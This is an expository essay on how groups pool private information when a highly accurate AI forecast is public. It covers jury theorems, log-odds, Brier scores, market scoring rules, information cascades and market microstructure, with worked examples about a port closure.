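# Superhumanly accurate AI forecasters and the pooling of independent information

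## What it means for a group to pool what its members know

Information aggregation means combining many people's evidence into one estimate, such as a vote, an average or a market price. It matters because, on most large questions, each person holds only a small piece of the evidence. Scholars have studied the mathematics since the eighteenth century, mostly for groups whose members are about equally accurate. Adding a very accurate AI forecaster would make a group much less equal.

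For example, a port may close next week. A nurse at a clinic near the docks has treated six crane operators for the same stomach illness since Monday. A shipping clerk has seen two carriers rebook their containers through another harbour. A local reporter has heard from a union official that the members have put off a strike vote, which makes a closure less likely. None of the three knows what the other two know. An AI forecasting system with an excellent record has just published an 80% probability that the port will close.

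Suppose all three believe the AI is much more accurate than they are, which makes it a dominant forecaster in their eyes. It is then easy for them to defer, either by adopting its forecast in place of their own evidence or by giving it heavy weight against that evidence. Each of them might be right to defer individually, yet the town might still end up with a worse estimate than its residents could have put together. Whether this happens depends on whether people still reveal what they know once the AI's forecast is out, whether they still try to find out new things, and whether anyone could tell if the AI were wrong or its owner had biased it. The answers may differ. For example, a reporter might keep phoning the union but print only the 80%, or might stop phoning altogether.

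An AI this dominant is still a projection. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems of mid-2026 were about level with superforecasters (people with a proven record among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments).

### Why many weak opinions can beat a good one

The nurse, the clerk and the reporter each hold a private signal, which is evidence that only one person has and that points to the right answer more often than chance. Suppose a person who relies on such a signal gets questions like this one right 70% of the time. If three such people vote independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time. With eleven voters, the majority is right about 92% of the time, and with 101, more than 99.99% of the time.

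Each person in the crowd of 101 is no more accurate than the lone voter, but the majority vote is. On average about 30 of the 101 will be wrong on a question, and the majority is wrong only if at least 51 are. That almost never happens if each person's mistakes are independent of everyone else's. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a single coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most land on the correct side.

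The benefit of pooling depends on independence, which people can lose just by reading the same thing, even if they never talk to or copy each other. Suppose the 101 people have no signals of their own and all rely on one bulletin from the harbour authority. The bulletin is right eight times in ten, and each reader interprets it correctly seven times in ten. A single reader is then right 62% of the time. The majority almost never misreads the bulletin, so it is right 80% of the time. A million more readers would not raise that figure, because they would all be relying on the same bulletin.

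Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved the general result that as a jury grows, its reliability approaches, but does not exceed, the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. In their example of misleading evidence, the wind has carried an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors vote to acquit, you would expect the eleventh to do the same, even in a secret ballot, because the ten mistakes suggest that the evidence is misleading. Dietrich's *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* describes a real case from 2007, just before the financial crisis, when economic advisers shared theoretical assumptions about the economy and were looking at the same apparently safe bank balance sheets.

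An AI that everybody consults can act like the bulletin. It can also act as an opinion leader, whom people sometimes follow instead of using their own judgment, and then how often they follow it matters a great deal. Suppose the AI is wrong about the port in the example of 101 people with independent 70% signals. If each person replaces their own view with the AI's one time in five, the majority is still right in about 89% of such cases. If they do so two times in five, the majority is right in about 5%. For a very large crowd, the majority switches from right to wrong at about 29% deference.

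Deferring to a superb AI forecaster harms the town only on the few questions the AI gets wrong, which are also the only ones where the town needed a second opinion.

### Adding up evidence

Votes lose much of what people know, because a hesitant yes counts the same as a confident one. Probabilities keep more of that information, and they can be pooled by simple addition when expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. An 80% chance, for example, is odds of 4 to 1. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds 1 to the log-odds, so odds of 4 to 1 have log-odds of 2.

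| Probability | Odds for | Log-odds (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 to 2 | −1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 67% | 2 to 1 | +1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | +2 |
| 89% | 8 to 1 | +3 |
| 94% | 16 to 1 | +4 |

Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* shows with a similar sum. The AI's 80% is +2. Suppose a wave of illness among crane operators is twice as likely if the port is about to close as if it is not. The nurse's evidence then adds 1. The carriers' rebooking is four times as likely, so the clerk's evidence adds 2. The postponed strike vote is half as likely, so the reporter's evidence subtracts 1. The total is +4, or 94%.

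That sum assumes the AI had none of the three facts. If its data included the carriers' bookings, the 80% already reflects the clerk's +2, and adding it would count it twice. The correct total would then be +2, and the answer would be 80%.

Averaging, the most common way to combine forecasts, can fall well short of pooling what a group's members know. Suppose three people start from even odds and each finds an independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each will forecast 67%, so the average is also 67%, but their combined evidence supports 89%.

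The scale also shows how a signal can be lost. Suppose a resident trusts the AI's 80% forecast that the port will close, but has a private signal, right 70% of the time, that it will stay open. Combining them gives about 63%. If the resident can publish that number, others can see that something lowered it from 80% and work out roughly what. If the resident can only answer yes or no, the answer is yes, the same as it would have been without the signal. When one person after another does this, economists call the result an information cascade.

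### Telling a good forecast from a bad one

Whether or not the port closes, that one outcome cannot show whether 80% was the right probability, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. One test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is necessary but rather weak. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

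The Brier score measures the difference. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains the modern version for yes-or-no events. An event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. An 80% forecast that the port will close scores 0.04 if it closes and 0.64 if it stays open. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

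Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He applied it to ten actual rain forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 for saying 30% every time, because they distinguished wet days from dry ones, which a constant forecast cannot do. Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the modern versions of these scores are half as large, 0.095 and 0.21.

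The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Brier warned that they could not beat the system by claiming unjustified certainty. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.16. Saying 100% to look decisive gives a worse expected score of 0.20.

### How a market turns trades into a probability

A scoring rule gets an honest number from each person separately, while a prediction market gets a single number from the whole group. People in the market trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if an event happens, and nothing otherwise. If the port contract sells for 80 cents, people can read the price as a probability of 80%. A trader who thinks the true chance is higher expects to profit by buying, and one who thinks it is lower expects to profit by selling. The clerk, who has seen the AI's forecast and the rebooked containers, puts the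 probability at 94% and so expects to make 14 cents on each contract bought at that price. The clerk's buying pushes up the price, which everyone else can see.

An ordinary market needs someone on the other side of the trade, and for a question about one port there may be nobody. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, avoided this problem with a market scoring rule, an automated market maker that always quotes a price and pays traders for moving it towards the truth. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one. When the outcome is known, they receive the score for their own probability and pay the score for the one they replaced.

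In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability of what actually happens from *p* to *q* receives *b* × log(*q*/*p*), where *b* is a sum that the sponsor chooses. If *b* is 100 dollars and the logarithm is natural, a clerk who moves the price from 80% to 94% gains about 16 dollars if the port closes and loses about 120 if it stays open. That is an expected profit of about 8 dollars for a clerk who believes 94%, and an expected loss of about 11 for one who believes 80% and is bluffing.

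Each trader pays off the one before, so the intermediate payments cancel. The sponsor's bill depends only on the starting and final prices, and five hundred trades cost no more than one trade between the same two prices. But the profit from a fact can depend heavily on when it arrives. If the clerk had come to a market at 50%, with no AI forecast, the rebooked containers would have justified a move to 80% and an expected profit of about 19 dollars. Because the AI's forecast had already moved the price to 80%, the expected profit from the same fact is 8 dollars. A sponsor who still wants the clerk's information can raise *b*, which *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats as the price the market maker pays for knowledge that then becomes public.

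Traders also have to learn from one another's trades, which can be difficult. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, set up markets with three traders, each holding one private signal that was equally likely to be yes or no. In one version the contract paid out only if all three signals were yes, and all three were. The initial chance of this was one in eight. If each trader moves the price to their own estimate of the chance of a payout, and knows that the others do the same, the first moves it to 0.25, the second to 0.5 and the third to 1. The price then reflects all three signals. When AI agents played the traders in January 2026, the median market in that version ended at only 0.73. Stronger models did better in April.

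Human traders also have trouble pooling private information. Galanis cites an analysis by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. If real markets behave like that, prices would reflect nearly all of a published AI forecast but might miss much of what the clerk knows about the containers. Even so, imperfect pooling can beat the alternatives. Among the successes that Hanson lists, markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight, and the Iowa Electronic Markets came closer to US presidential results than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons.

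### The most accurate forecaster can still lack a fact

A forecaster can have an excellent Brier score and add nothing to what a group already knows. ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasters. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led all the AI models on ForecastBench questions taken from prediction platforms. The model had the current market forecast in its prompt and mostly copied it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts and typically differed from them by half a percentage point, so anyone who already had the market price would have learned almost nothing from the model.

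Conversely, a forecaster with a mediocre record can have useful information that the best one lacks. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted in Granger 2001), J. M. Bates and Granger objected to picking the better of two forecasts and discarding the other, which "nearly always contains some useful independent information". The discarded forecast may draw on facts that the better one ignored, or it may make a different assumption about how the same facts relate. They were more cautious about the second case, which does not always lead to an improvement on the better forecast. For airline passenger numbers, a weighted combination of two forecasts could have smaller errors than either alone.

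The shipping clerk's knowledge is of the first kind, a fact. Across a hundred questions about trade and politics, the AI would easily beat the clerk, who would do well to defer to it on nearly all of them. On the question about the port, knowing about the containers may justify raising the forecast from 80% to 94%. But it justifies no change if the AI's data already included the bookings, and the clerk can't tell from the 80% alone whether the data included them.

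## People judging in turn after seeing the same AI prediction

The shipping clerk's problem gets harder when other people answer first. Suppose the town's residents take turns saying publicly whether the port will close, and each hears all the earlier answers. Each also has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and the port is initially as likely to close as to stay open. Even without an AI, most of the private signals will never be revealed. Economists explained why in the early 1990s, and in August 2026 researchers added an AI prediction that everybody sees to the same model.

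### Why two matching answers silence the third person

Abhijit Banerjee published one version of the model in 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently published another that year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In the second version, which is easier to follow, everyone wants to be right, reasons correctly, and knows that the others do too.

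The first resident has only a private signal and answers accordingly, so everyone can work out what that signal was. The second resident now has two signals. If they match, the second resident gives the answer they both support. If they conflict, they cancel because they are equally reliable, and the second resident is left at 50%. If we assume that people in this position go with their own signal, the second answer also reveals the second signal.

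Suppose the first two residents both answered "close", and the third has a signal for "open". With two signals for closing and one against, closing is 70% likely, so the third resident answers "close" too. A third resident with a signal for closing would have given the same answer. The fourth resident therefore learns nothing from the third's answer and faces the same choice as the third did, and so does everyone afterwards. This is an information cascade, and it happens even though each person gives the answer most likely to be right.

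If the first two answers differ, they cancel, and the third resident is in the same position as the first. Both signals in a pair are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. The other 42% of pairs split, and the process repeats with the next pair. The crowd ends up right with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%. For signals of accuracy *p*, the formula is *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). The chance of reaching the eleventh person without a cascade is about 1.3%, and on average between three and four people reveal their signals, so a town of a million is no more accurate than a town of fifty.

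The figure depends on what people do at 50%. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch had them toss a coin, which makes the second answer less informative and lowers the crowd's accuracy to about 75%. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, gives a formula that covers both cases. Under either rule, the order of the signals can change the whole town's answer. The town answers "close" if two signals for closing come before two for staying open, and "open" if the order is reversed.

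A cascade is also fragile because it rests on two signals' worth of evidence, no matter how many people join it. One new public fact about as reliable as a single private signal can start people using their own signals again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, with no public information, 1,000 people whose private signals are each right 75% of the time end up in the right cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public release along the way raises that to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

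### Cascades in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the model by paying participants for correctly guessing which of two urns was in use. Participants guessed in sequences of six. Each saw one private draw, which pointed to the right urn two times in three, and heard the earlier guesses before announcing their own. Cascades formed in most of the periods in which the early draws made one possible.

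The participants did not fully follow the theory, though. Goeree and colleagues report that participants whose own draw contradicted a cascade guessed against it more than 25% of the time, while those whose draw agreed with it did so nearly 5% of the time. A person who breaks a cascade therefore probably has a draw that contradicts it, and the people who come next can learn from that.

Goeree and colleagues then ran 322 much longer sequences of 20 or 40 people each. Cascades formed in every sequence, but only 25 had one that lasted to the end. In 84% of the breaks, the person who broke the cascade had a signal that contradicted it. New cascades then formed, and when the direction changed, it went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Their explanation is that people make more mistakes when a mistake loses them little. In a model with such mistakes, every answer reveals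 a little information, and the public view eventually converges on the truth.

That is encouraging, but people gave up little by breaking these cascades. In the port example, when a resident follows their own signal against an ordinary cascade, the answer they reject still has a 70% chance of being right. If the town is instead following an AI that is right 95% of the time, that chance is 89%. If Goeree and colleagues' explanation is right, breaks should be rarer in that case.

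### Adding an AI prediction that everyone sees

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, put an AI prediction at the start of the sequence of judgments. They had social media in mind, where users judge whether a news story is true after seeing an AI credibility label and other users' verdicts, but the same mathematics applies to the port.

Let the AI be right with probability α and each private signal with probability *q*, and suppose that their errors are independent. The AI predicts that the port will close. The first resident has a signal that it will stay open. The odds of closing are then

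α/(1 − α) × (1 − *q*)/*q*,

which is at least 1 whenever α is at least *q*. (If the two are exactly equal, Lu and colleagues assume that people go with the public view.) So if the AI is at least as accurate as one person's private signal, the first resident repeats its prediction whatever their own signal says. The second resident learns nothing from that answer and is in the same position. The cascade starts with the first person, and no private signal ever comes out. Lu and colleagues call this threshold the Gateway.

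The threshold is low enough that, when people's own signals are right 70% of the time, an AI that is right 71% of the time passes it. The crowd is then right 71% of the time, when it could have reached 84.5% without the AI. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes the same effect for any public announcement slightly more accurate than people's own signals. It also happens when the best-informed person speaks first. The survey mentions an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted from least to most senior, according to the Talmud.

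An AI less accurate than a private signal tilts the crowd towards its prediction but doesn't determine the outcome. Suppose again that it predicts closing. If the first resident's signal agrees, the resident answers "close", and the public evidence is now stronger than any one signal, so a cascade begins. If the signal disagrees, the resident answers "open", and the public evidence leans slightly towards staying open. A second "open" would then start a cascade against the AI's prediction, while a "close" would return the public evidence to where it began. From the start, one agreeing signal is therefore enough to begin a cascade towards the AI's prediction, while a cascade against it takes two disagreeing signals in a row.

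The chances follow from this. Suppose the AI is right, and let *x* be the probability that the crowd ends up agreeing with it. Either the first signal agrees, or the first disagrees and the second agrees, which brings the town back to the start:

*x* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*q* *x*, so *x* = *q*/(1 − *q* + *q*²).

With *q* at 0.7, the crowd preserves a correct prediction with probability 0.886. Now suppose the AI is wrong, so that each signal points away from its prediction with probability *q*, and let *y* be the probability that the crowd overturns it:

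*y* = *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*) *y*, so *y* = *q*²/(1 − *q* + *q*²).

That gives 0.620. For an AI past the threshold, the two probabilities are 1 and 0.

The AI's accuracy appears in neither formula. Improving a weak AI from 55% to 65% accuracy makes the crowd start on the right side more often, but no better at correcting the AI. When the AI's accuracy reaches 70%, the crowd abruptly loses all ability to correct it.

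A weak AI can even make the crowd less accurate. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the crowd is right about 78% of the time. Without the AI, it would be right 84.5% of the time if people who were at 50% followed their own signals. Because the AI's prediction already slightly favors one answer, a single person agreeing with it is enough to start a cascade, and the second person's answer then doesn't reveal their signal. If people at 50% would otherwise toss a coin, the same AI helps slightly.

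### When deference is the better choice

For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the model gives these chances that the town ends up with the right answer:

| What the residents do | If the AI is right | If the AI is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the AI | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Treat the AI as a weak clue and answer in turn | 88.6% | 62.0% | 87.3% |
| Answer in turn with no AI | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
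| 101 people vote independently | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Deferring to the AI beats judging in turn by more than ten percentage points in accuracy, so a town should welcome the AI if its only alternative is for people to judge after hearing one another's verdicts. But an independent vote is more accurate still, and 17 voters, rather than 101, are enough to reach 96% accuracy. Those 17 would also be right in 96% of the cases where the AI is wrong, provided their errors are independent of one another's and of the AI's.

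On the log-odds scale, the 95% accurate AI's prediction carries as much weight as about three and a half private signals. Four contrary signals would outweigh it, but nobody in the cascade can see all four.

Telling people to trust the AI less would not solve this. If they treated the 95% AI as a weak clue, they would correct more of its mistakes but also overturn more of its correct predictions, and would do worse overall. Lu and colleagues calculate that, with 70% signals, it is better to let the AI lead once it is right more than 84.5% of the time. This assumes that following a wrong prediction is as harmful as overturning a correct one. If it is ten times as harmful, the threshold by their formula is about 98%, and the 95% AI should not lead.

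People decide whether to defer to an AI based on how accurate they believe it is, so a crowd that overestimates the AI can end up only as accurate as the AI actually is. Lu and colleagues simulated an AI that was right only 55% of the time. When people knew it was weak, the crowd was right about 77% of the time. When people believed it was more accurate than their own signals, the crowd was right about 55% of the time.

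This can also mislead outside observers. Suppose a visitor hears ten residents in a row answer "close" without knowing that they had all seen the AI's prediction. If the visitor treats the answers as ten independent 70% signals, they will put the odds of closing at about 4,800 to 1. The correct odds are 19 to 1, the same as from the AI's prediction alone, because the answers added no information. Each further "close" multiplies the visitor's odds by 7/3 but leaves the correct odds unchanged. A poll of a thousand residents would seem to confirm the AI's prediction overwhelmingly, although the residents had only repeated it.

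### How people weighed an AI that did better than they did

Lu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of judgments. In each sequence, eleven participants took turns judging whether a news story was real or fake, and each could see the earlier judgments. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, participants saw the AI's prediction before forming their own impression, and in the rest they saw it afterwards. The AI was right on 75% of the stories, while the participants' own impressions were right about 51.5% of the time.

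Perfectly rational participants who knew these figures would have given one AI prediction as much weight as about 18 of their own impressions and copied it every time. But in the sequences that included an AI prediction, the first participant's verdict matched it only about 65% of the time. All eleven verdicts matched it in only 4% of the sequences where people saw the prediction first, and in 12% of those where they saw it later.

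The AI still had a strong influence. The majority was right in 71% of sequences when the AI was right, but in only 33% or 38% when it was wrong, depending on when people saw the prediction. Without an AI, the majority was right in about 54% of sequences.

Lu and colleagues estimated how much weight the average participant gave each piece of evidence. In sequences where people recorded an impression before seeing the AI prediction, the prediction got about half the weight of the participant's own impression (0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67), or about as much as three or four earlier participants' verdicts. In sequences where people saw the AI prediction first, it got as much weight as six earlier verdicts.

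Participants varied widely around this average. About 46% gave the AI roughly a third of the weight they gave their own impression. About 20% gave it nearly twice the weight of their own impression, enough to copy it even with no earlier verdicts to go on. The statistical model could not clearly classify the other 34%.

Most people kept using their own judgment, which helps a group only when its members know something relevant. In this experiment their judgment was nearly worthless, and relying on it made them less accurate. When the results are weighted by how often the AI was right, the majority was correct in about 61% or 62% of the sequences with an AI, compared with the 75% they would have reached by copying the AI every time.

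The AI in the experiment was also not a dominant forecaster, since it was wrong on one story in four. People might give far more than half the weight to an AI with a public record of being nearly always right. The share who copy it at once might also be much larger than 20%, though the experiment can't show how much larger.

The data also cast doubt on the independent vote in the table above. Across the 40 stories, the share of verdicts that agreed with the AI ranged from 12% to 100%. About a third of the sequences settled against the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that people tended to misread the same stories in the same way. If so, their errors were correlated, and a secret ballot would have improved accuracy much less than the formula for independent votes implies.

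### Finer answers and stronger evidence

The model's most pessimistic result, that people's answers reveal none of their private information, depends on those answers being yes or no. If residents could instead publish probabilities, such as the 63% reached by the resident who started from the AI's 80%, each number would reveal the signal behind it. With enough residents, the published probability would approach the truth even when the AI was wrong.

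Allowing slightly finer answers can make people reveal less. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives an example in which each person's signal is right 70% of the time and the penalty is the squared error. If people may answer only 0 or 1, the first person follows their signal. If they may also answer one half, the first person does so whatever their signal, because the expected penalty is 0.25 instead of 0.30. That answer reveals nothing, so everyone else answers one half too. Five options work much better than three, but if signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no improvement on three. Rounding has a similar effect in the port example. A resident with a 51% signal would move the AI's 95% to 95.2% or 94.8%, but would report 95% in both cases if asked for a whole number.

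Fine-grained choices also don't always keep a group from error when only an exactly right choice is rewarded. In Banerjee's version of the model, people choose any point on a line and are rewarded only if it is the right one. An earlier choice might be exactly right, so a later person does better to copy it than to shift it slightly, and the group can settle on a wrong point.

The other strong assumption is that every private signal is equally weak. In practice, most residents might have only a vague impression, while one has seen a signed order keeping the port open. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that the outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. If there is, the public view can become so strong that no signal can overturn it, and the crowd can stay wrong for ever. If there is no limit, someone with strong enough evidence eventually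 corrects the crowd's mistake, and in the long run everyone gets the right answer.

One of the survey's examples shows how this could work with an AI. In that example, signals are right 75% of the time overall, but there is no limit to how strong a signal can be. Suppose the 95% AI has made its prediction. The first resident has about a 10% chance of holding evidence strong enough to contradict the AI if it is wrong, but only a one in 400 chance if it is right. A contradiction would therefore cut the probability that the AI is right from 95% to about 33%, and later residents would go back to using their own signals.

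Every resident who follows the AI makes the public view a little stronger, so the next one needs stronger evidence to go against it, and it can take a long time for someone with such evidence to come along. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) studies how many people answer wrongly along the way in the basic model, which has no AI. With signals like those in the survey's example, the number of wrong answers is always finite, but its expected value is infinite because occasional wrong herds last extremely long.

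They also asked whether a planner could speed up learning by controlling what people find out about earlier answers and by paying people to give the less popular answer. For the class of signals they study, no such policy with a finite budget can fix learning that is too slow to begin with. Telling people more makes them more accurate but their answers less revealing, and telling them less does the opposite. The planner would have to keep offering large payments forever, although a well-designed scheme could pay out very little. By analogy, a town may need to do more than hide the AI's forecast from some people or offer a modest reward for contradicting it.

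How reassuring Smith and Sørensen's result is remains partly a matter of judgment because, as the survey points out, no data could distinguish signals that are very rarely decisive from signals that never are. And if private evidence takes even a little money or effort to obtain, people eventually stop obtaining it, which blocks learning in both cases. The model also leaves out market prices, which would adjust to the AI's forecast and could still let the clerk profit from knowing better.

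### Giving different people different AIs

A simpler remedy is to collect answers before anyone sees the AI or one another. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in 1992 that a group may do better if the first several people answer without seeing the others' choices. This keeps the group from losing what those people know, but they also answer without the AI's help, which could lead to worse decisions if they have to act on their answers.

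Lu and colleagues propose giving each person a separate AI prediction, with errors independent of everyone else's. They simulated a mixed crowd in which 60% of people gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much. With an 85% accurate AI, the crowd was right 85% of the time when everyone saw the same prediction and 99% of the time when each person saw a separate one. With a 60% accurate AI, separate predictions raised the crowd's accuracy from 77% to 88%.

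A wrong AI prediction slows a crowd down, so they also simulated bringing in a perfectly reliable expert whenever a crowd took unusually long to settle. This worked well for crowds that gave the AI little weight. In the mixed crowd with the 85% AI, it triggered a review in only 13% of cases, because people who trusted the AI too much settled the matter immediately.

Separate predictions help mainly by adding evidence from machines, and they do less to bring out what people know. The first resident still follows an AI that is 85% accurate over a private signal that is 70% accurate, so the first answer reveals what that resident's AI predicted and nothing about what the resident had seen. Similarly, the clerk's knowledge of the rebooked containers could still stay out of the public record. Over-trust even becomes useful, because people who stick with their own AI pass on its prediction instead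 of copying the crowd.

The remedy also assumes that someone can supply AIs whose mistakes are independent. If so, each AI could be considerably less accurate than the best one, and the group could still do better. The majority of seven independent AIs, each right 80% of the time, is right about 97% of the time, compared with 95% for a single, more accurate AI. If the seven learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 80% of the time, and the town would do better to follow the 95% AI.

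## A market with one trader who knows far more than the rest

When people are rewarded for voting correctly, the easiest way to be right is usually to copy a very accurate AI. A market instead rewards them for being closer to the truth than the price is. This stops the simplest kind of cascade and gives the clerk who has seen the rebooked containers a reason to act on that information. It may not give anyone a reason to look for such information in the first place.

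### Why a moving price stops the cascade

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and has predicted that the port will close, so the port contract trades at 95 cents. A resident has a private signal, right 70% of the time, that the port will stay open. Combining the two gives an 89% chance of closing, so the resident values the contract at 89 cents and sells. If the resident's signal had agreed with the AI, the resident would have valued the contract at nearly 98 cents and bought. Anyone watching the market can therefore infer the signal from the trade, whereas a yes-or-no vote would hide it because the resident would vote that the port will close in both cases.

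*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that price adjustments prevent herding when traders are uncertain only about how an event affects the asset's value. The price already contains the AI's forecast and whatever earlier trades revealed, so traders have only their private signals left to trade on. Even an AI that is right 99% of the time could not make traders in this kind of market ignore their own signals, whereas an AI barely more accurate than one private signal could do so to a whole town of voters.

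Herding can return when traders are unsure about more things. If they also don't know whether anything has happened, they may herd, but this need not distort the price, because the market discounts herd trades. If they don't know how well informed other traders are either, herding can temporarily push the price away from the asset's value. This last case seems the most relevant to an AI that everybody reads. If twenty people buy the port contract within an hour, onlookers may be unable to tell whether each knows someone at the docks or all twenty have read the same forecast.

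### What students did when the price moved

In *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market* (2005), Cipriani and Guarino tested the theory on students in New York and London. A coin toss decided whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Twelve students each privately drew a chip whose colour indicated the right value 70% of the time, and took turns to buy, sell or sit out. In some sessions the price stayed at 50 throughout. In others it moved after each trade to the level a rational observer would have set.

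The telling cases are those where one side was at least two trades ahead and the next student's chip pointed the other way:

| What the student did | Fixed price | Moving price |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the earlier trades | 52% | 12% |
| Traded on the chip | 22% | 46% |
| Did not trade | 26% | 42% |

The moving price nearly eliminated copying, and much of the remaining 12% was probably error. Students went against their own chip in 10% of decisions even when earlier buys and sells were equal and there was nobody to copy. Cipriani and Guarino reported in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2008) that finance professionals also seldom herded when the price moved.

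But fewer than half of the students in these cases used their information. When a student sat out, the price did not move, and nobody else learned what the chip had shown. Students sat out more often as the price became more extreme. The share sitting out was 16% when buys and sells were within one of each other, 22% when they differed by two or three, and 33% when they differed by more, which put the price above 96 or below 4. A dominant forecaster's predictions would often lie in that range.

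Cipriani and Guarino doubted that ordinary risk aversion could explain this. They suggested that students disliked the size of the possible loss, since someone who buys at 96 can lose 96 and gain only 4. Other students bet against an extreme price even though their own chip supported it, which also kept information out of the price. Prices were still fairly accurate. Half the time the final price was within 5 points of where it would have been if everyone had followed their chip, and the average gap was 12.

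### Why people avoid trading with someone who knows more

The market maker in the experiment would trade with anyone, even at a loss. In an ordinary market, a trader needs someone to take the other side and has to wonder why that person is willing.

Suppose the reporter, who knows about the postponed strike vote, offers to sell port contracts at 80 cents, and the clerk is eager to buy. If both are trading only because of what they know, the clerk's eagerness is evidence that the clerk has information the reporter lacks. The reporter should raise the estimate and may no longer want to sell. The clerk should reason the same way about the reporter's offer. One side's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both expect to profit once each accounts for the other's willingness to trade. This is the idea behind the no-trade theorem, which Milgrom and Stokey proved in 1982. It assumes that the traders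 started with the same beliefs and have no other reason to trade.

Real markets survive because some people trade for reasons other than expected profit. An importer who would lose money if the port closed might buy contracts as insurance and accept a small average loss on them. Informed traders' profits come from such losses, and a very well informed trader can take most of that money.

A model by Glosten and Milgrom, on which Cipriani and Guarino based their experiment, shows how this drives others out. Suppose the port is as likely to close as to stay open, and a dealer quotes one price for selling a contract and a lower one for buying it. A share *m* of the customers secretly use an AI that is always right. The rest, such as importers, buy and sell equally often for their own reasons. The dealer loses money to every AI user, so to break even it must recover that money from everyone else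 by selling at (1 + *m*)/2 and buying at (1 − *m*)/2. Those prices are 55 and 45 cents if 10% of customers use the AI, and 80 and 20 cents if 60% do.

Now a resident arrives with a 70% signal that the port will close. The contract is worth 70 cents to this resident, who buys at 55 but not at 80. Once more than 40% of customers use the AI, the resident is better off not trading, so the market price never reflects the resident's signal, which the resident already had and could have used for free.

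This happens because the AI's users keep its forecast to themselves. Trading on it secretly can drive out other people who already have information. If the AI publishes the forecast, its users lose their advantage over these people and over the dealer, who can set the two prices close together again. A market scoring rule also avoids the problem, because its sponsor agrees in advance to cover a limited loss and quotes everyone the same price.

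Even then, the clerk has to guess whether the AI has already taken the rebooked containers into account. If there is an even chance that it has, the clerk should move the price from 80% to only 87%, instead of 94%. With *b* still at 100 dollars, that cuts the expected profit from about $8 to about $1.70. The clerk would still trade, but other people would learn much less from the trade about what the clerk knows.

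### When looking is no longer worth a dollar

The clerk saw the containers while doing ordinary work. Suppose another resident would have to spend an afternoon at the docks to learn anything, at a cost of $1. The visit would produce a signal that is right two times in three and independent of everything the AI knows. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the expected profit from such a signal is *b* times the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

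For a price *p*, the chance that the signal will point to closing is *s* = (1 + *p*)/3. If *h*(*x*) = −*x* ln *x* − (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*), which measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, the expected profit is

*b* × [*h*(*s*) − *h*(2/3)].

For example, when the price is 80%, the signal will point to closing 60% of the time. The resident then moves the price to 88.9% and expects to make $2.83. The other 40% of the time, the resident moves it to 66.7% and expects to make $4.87. The resident's expected profit averages $3.65 across the two cases.

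| Price before the visit | After a signal for closing | After a signal for staying open | Expected profit | After paying $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% | $5.66 | $4.66 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 66.7% | $3.65 | $2.65 |
| 98% | 99.0% | 96.1% | $0.45 | −$0.55 |

The signal is equally strong in every row, since it always doubles or halves the odds, but it pays much less when the price is near certainty. The resident still goes to the docks if the AI has set the price at 80%, but stays at home if the price is above about 95.5%, as it is at 98%. Somebody who already had the signal would trade at all three prices.

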